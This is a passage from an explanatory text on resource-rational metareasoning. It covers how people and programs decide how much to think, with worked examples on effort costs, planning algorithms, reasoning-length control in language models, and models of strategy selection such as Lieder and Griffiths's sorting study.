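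Otto and colleagues explain that sharing pathways between tasks helps the brain learn, because what a person learns in one task carries over to others. But two tasks that use the same pathways can interfere with each other, so it may be best to do one at a time. On this view, limited attention is partly a sensible way to run a system that learns well.

Otto and colleagues test these accounts against the N-back task, in which people see a stream of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. People rate the task as more effortful as N increases. They give up money to avoid the hardest versions, and some choose physical pain instead. The lost opportunity to do something else does not obviously explain this, because a daydream is worth as much during the 3-back as during the 2-back. The 2-back could leave more capacity free for daydreaming, but the explanation then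 depends on how one defines the lost opportunity, and Otto and colleagues think that definition may be too flexible.

A third possibility is that mental effort is unpleasant in itself. Shenhav and colleagues start from this assumption, citing studies in which people delay their goals or forgo rewards to avoid demanding tasks. The assumption describes this behaviour well but does not explain why effort is unpleasant. One reason comes from an information-theoretic account, in which the effort a response requires is proportional to how far the person has to move from their initial tendencies, measured in bits.

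Suppose a person's habit gives a 90% chance of saying the word and a 10% chance of naming the colour, and the task requires the reverse. Shifting from the habit to the required probabilities takes 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.9), or about 2.5 bits. Reaching the same probabilities from an even chance of either response would take only about half a bit, and following the habit takes none. Overriding a strong habit is therefore much more demanding than choosing between responses that are equally ready.

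Lieder and colleagues combine time and intensity in one formula for graded control:

cost(s, c) = ω × t + exp(a × |c| + b)

The first term is the cost per unit of time, ω, multiplied by how long the process takes. The second is the cost of control, which they attribute to overlapping pathways. *a* sets how steeply this cost rises with intensity, and *b* sets its lowest level. In one Stroop experiment, the best-fitting values were *a* = 1.60 and *b* = −0.01. With these values, the second term is about 1.0 without control, 2.2 at half strength and 4.9 at full strength, so it rises more than twice as much over the second half of the scale as over the first. The exponential shape is an assumption, and it leads to moderate control more often than a straight line would.

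### Why reward rate is sometimes the wrong price

The average reward rate is the right price for time under certain conditions, such as when there is always more of the same work to do. Suppose a person sorts photographs for pay, spending 10 seconds on each and earning 5 cents, or half a cent a second. At that rate, spending two more seconds on each photograph would cost 1 cent. If the extra care earned 0.8 cents more per photograph, the person's pay would fall to about 0.48 cents a second. If it earned 1.2 cents more, pay would rise to about 0.52 cents a second. Comparing the extra earnings with the 1-cent cost leads to the right decision in both cases because the person could use those two seconds to sort other photographs.

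A chess player instead aims to checkmate the opponent before running out of time. Russek and colleagues explain that the average reward rate is then no longer a valid measure of the value of time. A player with a forced checkmate and five minutes left gains nothing by saving a minute, since unused time is worthless after the game. But one second could decide the result for a player with ten seconds left and twenty moves to make. The value of a second depends on the clock and the position, so Russek and colleagues estimated it from actual games.

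Boureau and colleagues describe further limits of the rule. It leaves out thinking whose benefits come much later, as when a manager spends time training a weak employee. It also treats a resource as either wholly occupied or wholly free, so it does not directly measure what is given up by using half of one's working memory, or by concentrating in a way that makes a decision both better and faster.

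### Thinking when actions make no difference

If an agent knows that every option leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, thinking cannot lead to a better choice. Every computation then has a negative VOC once the time and effort it takes are counted, so the agent should act at once, however much is at stake. For example, a person with a lottery ticket may win a fortune, but on the night of the draw they have no decision that thinking could improve.

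Partial control reduces thinking in steps. Suppose the woman suspects that the person she is meeting may have forgotten the appointment, in which case it makes no difference when she arrives. Let *q* be the chance that her arrival time matters. Every difference between the train and the bus shrinks in proportion to *q*, but each memory still costs 25 cents. Her best rule is then:

- if *q* is above about 0.81, recall trips until good or bad ones lead by two, as before;
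- if *q* is between 0.25 and 0.81, recall one trip and go;
- if *q* is below 0.25, leave without recalling anything.

Lieder, Goodman and Huys (2013), in *Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning*, reached the same general conclusion by modeling an agent that must solve a sequential decision problem while allocating its limited computation. The more control the agent believed it had, the more mental effort was worth investing. They connected this with learned helplessness, in which people or animals that have experienced uncontrollable events stop trying to cope, even when they could. For example, a dog that has received inescapable shocks may later accept shocks it could escape.

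If helplessness is a mistaken belief about control, thinking less is a reasonable response to that belief. The belief may persist because an agent that stops trying different actions gets little evidence that they matter. The 2013 model reproduced a pattern from studies of major depression, in which patients were less likely to repeat choices that had brought rewards or to avoid choices that had brought losses. That makes the explanation plausible, but other causes could produce the same pattern.

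Boureau and colleagues propose that the brain may use a shortcut, estimating the net benefit of control as controllability minus average reward, where controllability is how much better the best action is than a typical or random one. They present this as a rough approximation, and it can be badly wrong. For a pedestrian at the edge of a motorway, controllability is very high because staying put is far better than stepping out, but the right choice is obvious and further thinking would gain nothing.

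### The trouble with a cost that can fit anything

The table of control levels shows how easily a researcher can choose a cost to fit the behaviour. With the costs in the table, moderate control is the best choice at 10 cents. If a participant exerts strong control instead, the researcher can still call that optimal by assuming that strong control costs this person 1.5 cents rather than 3.

In the 2018 simulations by Lieder and colleagues, the fitted cost of control varied widely between tasks. The fitted values of *a* imply that full control cost about 5 times as much as no control in one colour-word Stroop experiment and 7 times as much in another. The ratio was about 65 in a task with coloured squares and almost 150 in one where people named pictures of animals. The value people were assumed to place on being right, apart from any payment, ranged from 1.6 to 18 cents. Costs may well differ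 between tasks, but the theory did not predict these figures in advance.

Someone may perform badly because they find control costly or because they care little about the reward, and their performance alone may not show which. If an experiment pays nothing for correct answers, doubling both the value of being right and all the costs would leave the best choice the same. *Estimating the costs of cognitive control from task performance* (Musslick, Cohen and Shenhav, 2018) examines the pitfalls of inferring these costs from performance.

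The theory becomes testable once the researcher has to keep the cost of control the same across pay levels, even if that cost is unknown. In the table's example, strong control gives ten more correct answers in a hundred than moderate control, which is worth an average of 1 cent a trial when a correct answer pays 10 cents and 3 cents when it pays 30. Anyone who prefers strong control at the lower pay should therefore also prefer it at the higher pay. If they switch to moderate control instead, no fixed cost can explain the change, provided they value the extra money and their accuracy at each level of control has stayed the same.

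Researchers can also measure the cost separately, for example by finding how much they have to pay someone to choose a demanding task over an easy one. In *Novel methods for measuring the cost of cognitive control*, Bustamante, Baker and colleagues used a foraging game as well as a direct choice between tasks. In such games, participants collect rewards from a source that gradually runs down, and they have to do mental work to travel to a fresh one. The longer they stay with a poor source to avoid the work, the more costly the work must be to them. Researchers can then use the measured cost to make a prediction about a different task. It may not transfer perfectly, since Otto and colleagues report that people's ratings and choices about effort shift with the context.

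Another approach is to change the cost and see whether behaviour changes with it. In *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) manipulated the cost of time while people made perceptual decisions. Researchers who set the change in cost themselves have much less freedom to explain away the result.

Lieder and colleagues defend their 2018 model differently, arguing that its qualitative predictions, such as more control after cues that signal a clash, follow from the assumption that people learn the value of control, whatever its exact cost. They also predicted how people learned to direct attention in a visual search task without fitting any free parameters to those data. This is better evidence than a fit, although they based the model's timing on response times from the same experiment.

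Measuring the cost independently does not help if the rest of the model is wrong. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* challenges the evidence for a control mechanism that was inferred from people's choices in an earlier experiment. If a model leaves out some ordinary feature of how people choose, its control parameters may compensate for the omission, and people will appear to be adjusting their control when they are not.

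## Can the value of thinking be estimated cheaply enough?

The best rule for the woman in the hall came from working backwards through every balance of good and bad memories. That takes far longer than recalling a bus trip, and if she did it each morning she would miss her appointment. She could first work out whether the calculation is worth doing, but that takes time too, and each decision about how to decide seems to need another one before it.

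According to Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, Russell and Wefald themselves considered it intractable to choose computations optimally. Sezener argues that controlling a good reasoner perfectly may well be worse than not controlling it, because the program uses more computation to reach the same answer. Training a neural network involves a similar trade-off. Random changes to the network take almost no computation and achieve little, while Newton's method calculates the best local step but needs a great deal of computation to do so. Stochastic gradient descent takes rough steps that need little computation, and it often works best because a program can take so many more of them.

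### How hard is perfect control?

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov, Kamar and Horvitz, 2015) analyses agents that plan as they go, such as a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. At each step, the rover can either take the action its plan currently recommends or spend the step running its planning program a little longer. Both choices carry a penalty. A state in this problem combines the rover's situation with everything the planning program has worked out so far.

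Lin proves that finding the optimal rule for when to plan is at most polynomially harder than planning itself. If the planning program takes *n* steps, the time to find the rule grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The method in the proof is to run the planning program to the end, record every stage it passes through, and solve the decision problem made up of those stages.

This is a good result by the standards of complexity theory, but the rover can't use it, because the method begins by finishing the planning that the rover was deciding whether to start. Lin concedes that a better method might exist, but nobody can count on one without further assumptions about the planning program. The proof also assumes that the rover knows in advance how its planning will go. Finding the rule takes time on top of the planning, so the rover would have to decide how much time to give it, which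 brings back the regress.

This theorem sets an upper limit on how much harder optimal metareasoning can be than reasoning. It does not show that metareasoning must be harder, although Sezener cites it as proof of that. The case against perfect control depends on the practical obstacles.

An agent can still avoid the regress by using a rule that takes too little computation to need supervision. It can approximate the value of computation as each decision arises or learn a rule in advance.

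Lin's own program estimates the value of more planning as it runs, by extrapolating from its recent progress. The planner keeps an upper bound on the cost of each action and lowers these bounds as it plans. The program assumes that the next round of planning will repeat some random fraction of the last round's drop in each bound, anywhere from none to all, and that the fraction is the same for every action. Suppose one action has a bound of 98 and another a bound of 100, and the last round lowered them by 2 and 10. If the fraction is above a quarter, the second action's bound will fall below the first's. On average another round would save 2.25, so the program keeps planning if a round costs less than that.

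Lin tested the program on a grid of 100 by 100 cells with strong winds and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. In the simplest setting, it beat every fixed schedule, such as planning for a set number of rounds and then acting, even with the best number for that setting. The program gained little when the wind carried the agent away from its goal during planning. In that setting, planning for one to three rounds at the start was close to optimal.

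This program is myopic because it treats each round of planning as the last. Lin tried looking several rounds ahead, but errors in the forecasts accumulated and performance was poor. Looking further ahead is only useful if the agent can predict what its later thinking will achieve.

### Looking ahead along one option at a time

Hay and colleagues proposed an approximation that looks further ahead without considering every combination of computations. Their blinkered policy considers series of computations of any length, provided that they all concern the same option. It works as follows:

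1. For each option, take the highest expected value among the other options and treat it as a sure payoff.
2. Work out the best way to think about a choice between this option and that sure payoff.
3. Do the computation with the highest value according to these small problems, or stop if none is worth its cost. Then start again with the updated beliefs.

The policy is exact when only one option is uncertain, so it finds the plan that the myopic rule missed, which is to run up to two more simulations of option B. With more options, the work grows only in proportion to their number, because each one adds a separate small problem. But the policy requires each computation to give information about only one option.

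In the earlier three-option example, suppose the fallback is worth 0.6. The best plan, which gains 0.10 on average after costs, is to examine option 2 and, if it turns out badly, examine option 1. The blinkered policy doesn't consider plans that involve more than one option. It values examining option 2 at −0.025 and examining option 1 at 0.05, so it starts with option 1 and gains only half as much as the best plan.

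Hay and colleagues compared the blinkered policy with several others on a problem with 25 options, each with an unknown chance of success between 0 and 1. They ran 1,000 trials and subtracted a penalty for each simulation from the trial's result. The blinkered policy did clearly better than all the others. The myopic rule stopped improving as the penalty shrank, because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. UCB1, a standard bandit rule that favours options with good averages or few trials, did worse even when the researchers gave it a good stopping rule.

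### Doing without a prior

The blinkered policy needs a prior, meaning starting beliefs about how good each option might be. Go programs often have no prior, so Hay and colleagues derived upper limits on the value of further simulations that hold for any distribution of results between 0 and 1.

More simulation can change the choice in two ways: the leading option may fall behind the runner-up, or another option may overtake the leader. For an option that is not in the lead, the limit per simulation is

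2 × (1 − *L*)/*n* × exp(−1.37 × *n* × (*L* − *m*)²)

where *L* is the leader's average result, *m* is this option's average and *n* is the number of times the program has already simulated it. Suppose the leader averages 0.6. After ten simulations, an option averaging 0.5 has a limit of 0.070, while one averaging 0.3 has a limit of 0.023. If the program has simulated the 0.5 option a hundred times instead, its limit is only 0.002. A similar formula covers the leader. The program simulates the option with the highest limit, and can stop once every limit is below the cost of a simulation.

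In another test with 25 options and between 200 and 2,000 simulations, averaged over 10,000 trials, UCB1 always did considerably worse than this method.

The harder test was Go on a small 9-by-9 board. Many Go programs of the time used UCT, a search rule that applies UCB1 at every position in the tree of possible moves. Hay and colleagues modified a strong program called Pachi to use their limits when choosing which of its own next moves to simulate, and UCT for all later moves. When the limits fell below a threshold, the program stopped simulating and saved its unused simulations for later in the game. It played against a version of Pachi that used UCT throughout, had the same number of simulations per move, and could also save unused ones.

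The researchers tried a range of thresholds, playing 1,000 games at each setting. The modified program did best with 10,000 simulations per move, winning 64% of its games. The best result from many settings somewhat overstates a method's strength, but luck alone would almost never produce 64% in 1,000 games between equal players. Saving simulations for later helped most when the program had a moderate number per move. With too few, stopping early led to poor moves, and with very many, extra simulations later made little difference.

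### Valuing thoughts deeper in a plan

Hay and colleagues had no better method than UCT for positions further down the tree, where simulations serve to improve the estimate of an earlier move. Sezener and Dayan addressed this by giving every action two values. An action's static value is what it is worth if the agent does no more thinking after taking it, and its dynamic value is what it is worth if the agent will learn everything about its later options before choosing among them. In the two-room example, the static values are equal, but the room with five boxes has the higher dynamic value. If the agent will do some further thinking but not an unlimited amount, an action's true value lies between the two.

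The value of a computation is then how much it is expected to raise the highest static value or the highest dynamic value among the available actions. Sezener and Dayan prove that a program that always picks the computation with the highest value, on either definition, will find the best action given unlimited time. The static version is fairly easy to calculate under their assumptions. The dynamic version requires the expected maximum of many uncertain quantities, which is so hard to calculate that they replace it with an upper bound.

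In the first test, an agent went left or right at each of seven forks to reach one of 128 payoffs, and strayed into the wrong branch a quarter of the time. It could run at most 128 simulations, or one per payoff on average. The static version did best when the payoffs were correlated, partly because it was the only method tested that used the correlation. When the payoffs were uncorrelated, it tied with a Bayesian form of UCT and beat the rest.

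The second test was peg solitaire on a 4-by-4 board with nine pegs. The static version removed the most pegs when simulations were scarce, which makes sense because an agent that will soon run out of simulations cannot expect to do much more thinking. With many simulations, the dynamic version matched the best rival method.

These comparisons gave each method the same number of simulations and did not count the time it took to choose them. Sezener and Dayan acknowledge that their calculation may take a lot of computing, and may be worthwhile only when the simulations do too.

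### Learning the rule in advance

Callaway and colleagues moved most of the work to before the decision. Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, relies on the fact that the gain from thinking, before costs, lies between the gain from a single computation (the myopic gain) and the value of perfect information, which are both easier to calculate. The method estimates the value of computation as a weighted average of the two, minus a multiple of the cost of one computation to allow for later ones:

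estimated VOC = *w*₁ × myopic gain + *w*₂ × perfect-information gain − *w*₃ × cost

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1, and *w*₃ is at least 1. For problems with many unknowns, Callaway and colleagues add a third gain to the average, the gain from perfect information about only the unknowns relevant to the computation.

For the woman in the hall, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and a multiplier of 2.6 work well at 25 cents a memory:

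| Lead of good or bad memories | Myopic gain | Perfect-information gain | Estimated VOC | Exact VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $3.00 | +$1.15 | +$0.90 |
| 1 | $0.00 | $2.00 | +$0.15 | +$0.15 |
| 2 | $0.00 | $1.20 | −$0.17 | −$0.19 |

The estimate is too high in the first row, but it has the right sign in every row, so she would stop at the right point. If she used only the myopic gain, she would stop at a lead of one. With only the perfect-information gain, and the cost counted once, she would stay in the hall until the lead reached five.

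To find good weights, the program tries one set on many practice problems and records the average result. It then fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next set to try. The program needs little practice because it has only three free numbers to find.

Callaway and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of problem. In the first, a program had to predict which of two outcomes would happen, and could gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, with a penalty for each. The learned rule never performed more than 5.2% below the best possible rule, which the researchers could calculate exactly. Over the range of penalties where gathering more than one piece of evidence was best, the learned rule did 20% better than the myopic rule on average.

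The second problem was to choose among two to five options by simulating them, as in the 25-option test. The third was to plan a route through a branching map of up to 127 places. Each place had a hidden gain or loss of one point, which the program could reveal in exchange for a deduction from its score. The table gives average scores after deducting points for thinking.

| Rule | Choosing an option | Planning, per move |
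|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.660 | not calculated for large maps |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 (adapted version) |
| Learned weights | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Compute as much as allowed | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The blinkered policy did slightly better at choosing an option, where each simulation concerns only one option, but worse at planning, where one place can lie on several routes. On the two smallest map sizes, the learned rule reached 98.4% of the best possible score. A standard deep-learning method scored 0.58 on the second problem, despite having more than five times as much practice.

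None of these scores accounts for the time it takes to apply the rule, so Callaway and colleagues included it in their tornado example. The official has 24 hours and one supercomputer to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate, and each weather simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The learned rule took one to three milliseconds to choose each simulation. Even when the researchers counted each choice as taking 3.6 seconds, the rule had time for at most one fewer simulation, and it led to better evacuations than dividing the simulations equally among the cities. In further tests with unrealistically fast simulations, the rule often did better than equal division even when it had time for only half as many simulations. It stopped being useful once choosing a simulation took much longer than running it.

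The comparison leaves out training time. Someone still has to decide how long to train, so the regress remains, but they make that decision only once, and the time it takes is spread over every later use of the rule. Two other limits are harder to get around. The time needed to calculate the value of perfect information exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, and the program needs an accurate model of what its own computations will do.

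The tests show that a near-optimal rule can take little computation to apply. They don't show that people use such a rule, since no people took part. Based on other studies, Callaway and colleagues suggest that people also learn from experience which mental operations are worthwhile. If so, the woman in the hall would never need to solve her problem from scratch, because she would have learned from many earlier mornings roughly when to leave.

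### Language models that decide how long to reason

The same choice arises for language models that write out their reasoning before answering, and researchers have begun to train models to make it. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata et al., 2024) turned the value of computation into a training reward. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes the reward for a piece of reasoning as the increase it brings in the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, minus a penalty for every token (a word or part of a word). If the penalty is 0.001, reasoning that raises the probability from 20% to 80% increases the logarithm by 1.39, so the reward stays positive for almost 1,400 tokens. For reasoning that raises it from 90% to 95%, the limit is only 54 tokens. Models trained this way reasoned briefly about easy problems and at greater length about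 hard ones.

Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, trained a second, smaller model to control a reasoning model without changing the reasoning model itself. At paragraph breaks, the controller reads the reasoning so far and either lets it continue or gives an instruction to be more concise, skip unnecessary steps, or finish. In training, the controller was rewarded for each correct answer, with a bonus if the reasoning was shorter than in other correct attempts. On four mathematics and science benchmarks, it raised the average accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters from 53.3% to 59.0% and cut the length of its output by 47%. Without further training, it cut the output of a related model with 32 billion parameters by 46%, while accuracy fell from 62.3% to 62.1%.

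Wen and colleagues describe their method as resource-rational metareasoning, but their controller learns directly which instructions tend to work, without estimating the value of a computation. Their result is therefore better evidence for learning to control thinking than for any particular formula for that value.

A language model can also answer better after thinking less, which is odd in theory because an ideal reasoner can always ignore an unhelpful thought. But a language model continues from the text it has already written, so more thinking may change a correct answer to a wrong one. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (2026) argues that the value of computation can be negative for agents built on language models, contrary to the classical assumption.

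Without such training, models can be poor at dividing their effort between tasks. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, showing the points for each question and setting a single limit on total reasoning. The models mostly worked through the questions in order and put too much effort into the early ones. In the longest exams, the effort a question received had a correlation of −0.48 with its position and only 0.11 with its points. Telling the models to plan made them spread their effort more evenly, but they still did not focus it on the questions worth the most points.

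### Thinking and learning at the same time

In the planning problems so far, the agent knows how its actions work and only has to think through the consequences. A gambler facing unfamiliar slot machines has to learn the odds by playing, while also thinking ahead about what they could learn from each play. *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (Godara and Alemán, 2024) extends the metalevel MDP to such cases and calls the result a meta-BAMDP. The name comes from the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that learns how its environment works as it acts.

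The state now includes both the gambler's beliefs about the odds and how much of the tree of possible future wins and losses the gambler has worked out. Each computation extends the worked-out part by one possible play and its outcomes. Beyond that part, the gambler assumes that they will stick with whichever machine looks best at that point and learn nothing more. The number of partly worked-out trees grows exponentially with the number of plays, so only tiny problems can be solved exactly. Godara and Alemán prove two theorems that simplify the problem.

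The first is that under the optimal policy, any thinking before a play ends by changing which machine the gambler will play. The gambler should put off thinking that would not change the play, since most of the futures it concerns will never happen. The woman in the hall, by contrast, can recall a trip and find that it confirms her choice, because her memory could have gone either way. Expanding the tree involves no chance, so an ideal policy can take account in advance of where the thinking will lead. A real gambler could not know this without doing the thinking, so the theorem helps researchers find the ideal policy but does not give the gambler a test to apply.

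The second theorem is that expanding the tree never lowers the estimated value of a machine. Take two untried machines, whose chances of paying out are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, with two plays left. Without planning, the gambler expects one win. Considering the possible results of the first play raises this to 1.083, because the gambler sees that they could switch machines after a loss. The estimates can't exceed the value under perfect planning. If one machine's current estimate is at least as high as the most the other could reach, further thinking can't change the choice, and the gambler should play.

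Even with these shortcuts, Godara and Alemán had to limit how far the gambler could plan. They allowed one expansion at a time, and found the same results when they raised the limit to eight. They then simulated gamblers with different penalties for thinking, on two machines that each paid out half the time. As the penalty rose, the gamblers were less inclined to try a machine just because they were uncertain about it, and they repeated their choices more often. Published experiments had found both changes in people under time pressure or with other demands on their memory. The simulations match those experiments only in the direction of the effects, and many simpler accounts would also predict that busy people repeat their choices more.

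The model also makes a less obvious prediction that would be a better test of it. When thinking takes little effort, gamblers will think most if both machines rarely pay out, but when thinking takes a lot of effort, they will think most if both machines pay out often.

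## How the theory explains the choice of a mental strategy

Someone sorting 64 numbered cards normally picks a procedure and follows it to the end, without weighing up each comparison first. Most tasks allow several procedures. A child adding 3 and 5 can recall the answer, count up from 3, or count up from 5, which takes two fewer steps than counting from 3. Psychologists call the choice among such procedures the strategy selection problem.

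The choice matters because no strategy is best in every situation. Suppose a person is choosing between two gambles whose payoffs depend on which of three outcomes occurs. Gamble A pays $5, $1 or $2, and gamble B pays $4, $3 or $3. A careful person can work out the expected value of each gamble, which is called the weighted-additive strategy. Someone in a hurry can use the lexicographic heuristic, comparing the gambles only on the most probable outcome and taking the one that pays more.

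If the three outcomes have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, A is worth $4.25 and B is worth $3.80. Both strategies lead to A, and the heuristic takes much less work. If the probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30%, A is worth $2.90 and B is worth $3.40. The heuristic still leads to A, which now gives its user 50 cents less on average than B would.

### The value of a whole strategy

Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, apply the value of computation to whole strategies:

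VOC(*s*, problem) = E[*U* | problem, *s*] − γ × E[*T* | problem, *s*]

*U* is the utility of the decision that strategy *s* leads to, *T* is how long the strategy takes, and γ is the opportunity cost of each unit of time.

Like EVOC, this formula does not subtract the value of acting immediately, so a person who uses it to decide whether to think at all has to include "choose at random" or "skip this one" among the strategies. Lieder and Griffiths include both in some of their simulations.

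The price of time can change which strategy is better. Suppose a careful strategy earns 9 cents a problem and takes 20 seconds, while a quick one earns 7 cents and takes 5 seconds. If time costs 0.1 cents a second, the careful strategy is worth 7 cents a problem after subtracting the cost of time, and the quick one is worth 6.5. At 0.3 cents a second, the careful strategy is worth 3 cents and the quick one 5.5. The two are worth the same at about 0.13 cents a second, or $4.80 an hour.

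Most problems never recur in exactly the same form, so a person can't find the best strategy for each one by trying every strategy on it. They have to choose based on the features they can see before solving the problem. Lieder and Griffiths therefore define the ideal solution as a rule that assigns a strategy to each combination of visible features and has the highest average value of computation (VOC) across the problems a person encounters in their environment.

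### Two ways to sort a list

Sorting makes a good test case because computer scientists know exactly how much work each procedure takes. In cocktail sort, a person goes through the list comparing neighbours and swapping any pair in the wrong order, then does the same in the other direction, and continues until a pass needs no swaps. In merge sort, they combine single items into sorted pairs, pairs into sorted fours, and so on until one list remains.

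Lieder and Griffiths timed 200 people who followed one procedure or the other step by step, and fitted an equation to each set of times, in seconds:

cocktail sort = 19.59 + 0.19 × comparisons + 0.31 × moves

merge sort = 13.98 + 1.10 × comparisons + 0.52 × moves

Two lists each contain 64 cards, numbered 1 to 64. One is in ascending order, except that card 50 comes ten places too early. The other is in descending order, except that card 50 comes ten places too late. In the table, each swap counts as one move, and cocktail sort is assumed to skip cards already in their final place. A sorted list is worth $1.50 and time is valued at $7 an hour, the rate that Lieder and Griffiths use in several simulations.

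| List | Strategy | Comparisons | Moves | Time | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly sorted | Cocktail sort | 125 | 10 | 46 seconds | $1.41 |
| Nearly sorted | Merge sort | 201 | 384 | 7 min 15 s | $0.65 |
| Nearly reversed | Cocktail sort | 2,016 | 2,006 | 17 min 4 s | −$0.49 |
| Nearly reversed | Merge sort | 201 | 384 | 7 min 15 s | $0.65 |

Merge sort takes the same time on both lists because it moves every card in each of six rounds, whatever their starting order. Cocktail sort finishes after two passes if the list is nearly sorted, but on the nearly reversed list it must move almost every card past almost every other. A person who always used the strategy with the better average over these two lists would choose merge sort and waste more than six minutes on the nearly sorted one.

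### Learning to predict each strategy's performance

The person can't count the comparisons and moves without doing the sorting, so in the model they estimate each strategy's running time from features they can see beforehand. For sorting, Lieder and Griffiths use the length of the list and the number of places where a card is higher than the next one. Both example lists have length 64, but the nearly sorted list has one such place and the nearly reversed list has 62.

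For each strategy, the person learns one set of weights for predicting reward and another for predicting time:

estimated VOC = Σ (reward weight × feature) − γ × Σ (time weight × feature)

The features can include products and logarithms of the basic ones, which helps because merge sort's running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list times the logarithm of that length. When the outcome is either right or wrong, a logistic regression predicts the chance of being right. After each use of a strategy, the model updates the weights by Bayesian inference from the resulting reward and time, and it drops features that don't help predict them.

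A person who predicts reward and time separately can adjust as soon as time becomes more valuable. If they know that the careful strategy earns 9 cents in 20 seconds, they can calculate that its net value falls from 7 cents to 3 when the value of time rises from 0.1 to 0.3 cents a second. They would need new experience to adjust if they had learned only the net value of 7 cents. Lieder and Griffiths found that separate predictions improved the fit in some of their simulations but not in others, and they concede that the advantage may depend on incidental assumptions of the model.

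The person also has to learn γ. In the model, they use their own reward rate, starting from a guess that carries as much weight as one minute of experience. If the guess is one point a second, the estimate is

γ = (60 + points earned so far) / (60 + seconds spent so far)

After earning 1,200 points in four minutes, or 5 a second, the person would value time at 4.2 points a second.

If there is always another problem of the same kind to solve, as in the earlier example of sorting photographs for pay, any strategy with a positive VOC at the current reward rate earns more per second than the person does now. The person can therefore use this rate to judge strategies, even though it depends on the strategies used so far.

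### Trying strategies that may be better

The choice of a strategy is a bandit problem, unlike the choice of which option to simulate. Trying out a bad strategy leads to real mistakes and takes up time. But someone who always uses the strategy with the best record may never discover that another is better.

Lieder and Griffiths resolve this with Thompson sampling, which W. R. Thompson proposed in 1933. For each strategy, the model randomly draws one set of weights from the person's current beliefs about them, so more plausible weights are more likely to be drawn. It then calculates each strategy's VOC from these weights and picks the strategy with the highest VOC. For the value of time, it uses the average estimate instead of a random draw.

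A person might believe that a familiar strategy is worth about 10 points on a problem, with a standard deviation of 1, and that a newer one is worth about 8, with a standard deviation of 3. If these beliefs follow bell curves, the newer strategy will come out ahead in about 26% of random draws from them. If further trials leave its estimate at 8 but reduce the standard deviation to 1, that figure falls to 8%. The person therefore experiments mostly where they still have something to learn. Because the draws are random, two people with identical experience may choose differently on the same problem, and so may one person on two occasions.

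Thompson sampling is a good approximation to the best way to learn, which would maximise the total VOC over all the problems a person will ever face. That is far harder to work out.

Once a person has learned the weights, choosing a strategy takes only a few multiplications and additions, so they don't need to decide how long to spend choosing. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that a small neural network for each strategy could do the calculation, and that the brain might need only a fraction of a second. This mechanism is a conjecture, since their evidence is only about which strategies people choose.

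The approach began with the computer science problem of choosing an algorithm to suit the input. In *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection*, Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues (2014) treated this problem as a special case of metareasoning. Their method chose sorting algorithms better than existing methods did, and they then used it to model how people choose mental strategies.

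### What the rival theories say people learn

In 1978 the psychologists Lee Roy Beach and Terence Mitchell proposed that people choose a strategy by explicitly weighing its benefits against its drawbacks. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1993), in *The Adaptive Decision Maker*, developed this into an account in which people balance effort against accuracy. Researchers in this tradition measure effort by counting elementary operations, such as reading a number or comparing two numbers. The account predicts that people will turn to simpler strategies under time pressure, or when one outcome is much more probable than the rest.

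The theory leaves open how people find the right balance between effort and accuracy. Calculating the effort and accuracy of every strategy would usually take longer than carrying out the most accurate one. Many researchers therefore proposed that people learn from experience which strategy to use.

Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto published the theory of strategy selection learning, or SSL, in 2006. In SSL, people learn an expectancy for each strategy, which starts at an initial value and grows by the reward they receive each time they use the strategy. *The importance of learning when making inferences* explains that people select each strategy with probability proportional to its expectancy. If two strategies start at 15 and one earns 10 points, the expectancies become 25 and 15, so the person chooses the successful strategy 62.5% of the time.

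RELACS, a model by Ido Erev and Greg Barron, keeps a running average of each strategy's payoffs that gives more weight to recent ones. With a learning rate of 0.1, a payoff of 15 raises an average of 5 to 6. People mostly choose the strategy with the highest average, but they choose more randomly when payoffs vary a lot.

SCADS, which Jeff Shrager and Robert Siegler designed to explain how children learn addition, does distinguish between types of problem. Using a strategy strengthens its association with that type of problem, especially if the answer was right, and also its association with problems in general. The child picks the strategy with the highest product of these two strengths. This can go wrong when one type of problem is much more common. Suppose counting on fingers has a strength of 28 for common problems and 2 for rare ones, while recalling the answer has strengths of 6 and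 4. If the general strengths are the totals, 30 and 10, the products for a rare problem are 60 and 40, so the child counts on their fingers even though recall is more strongly associated with that type. SCADS also needs someone to specify the types in advance. But it explains how children discover new strategies, which Lieder and Griffiths's model does not cover.

The closest rival is ACT-R, a general computer model of the mind based on John Anderson's work. In ACT-R, people tend to choose strategies with a high value of *P* × *G* − *C*, where *P* is the estimated chance of success, *G* the value of reaching the goal and *C* the estimated cost. This is nearly the same as a strategy's VOC when the outcome is success or failure. But ACT-R's learning mechanism does not use similarities between problems, so a person who succeeded on one long list would learn no more about another long list than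 about a short one.

The important difference between these theories and the feature-based model is that in Lieder and Griffiths's model, a person can choose a strategy for each problem based on its features, even if they have never met that combination of features before. The other theories can also account for the time spent thinking since, as Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge, one can subtract a penalty for that time from the rewards in SSL, RELACS or SCADS.

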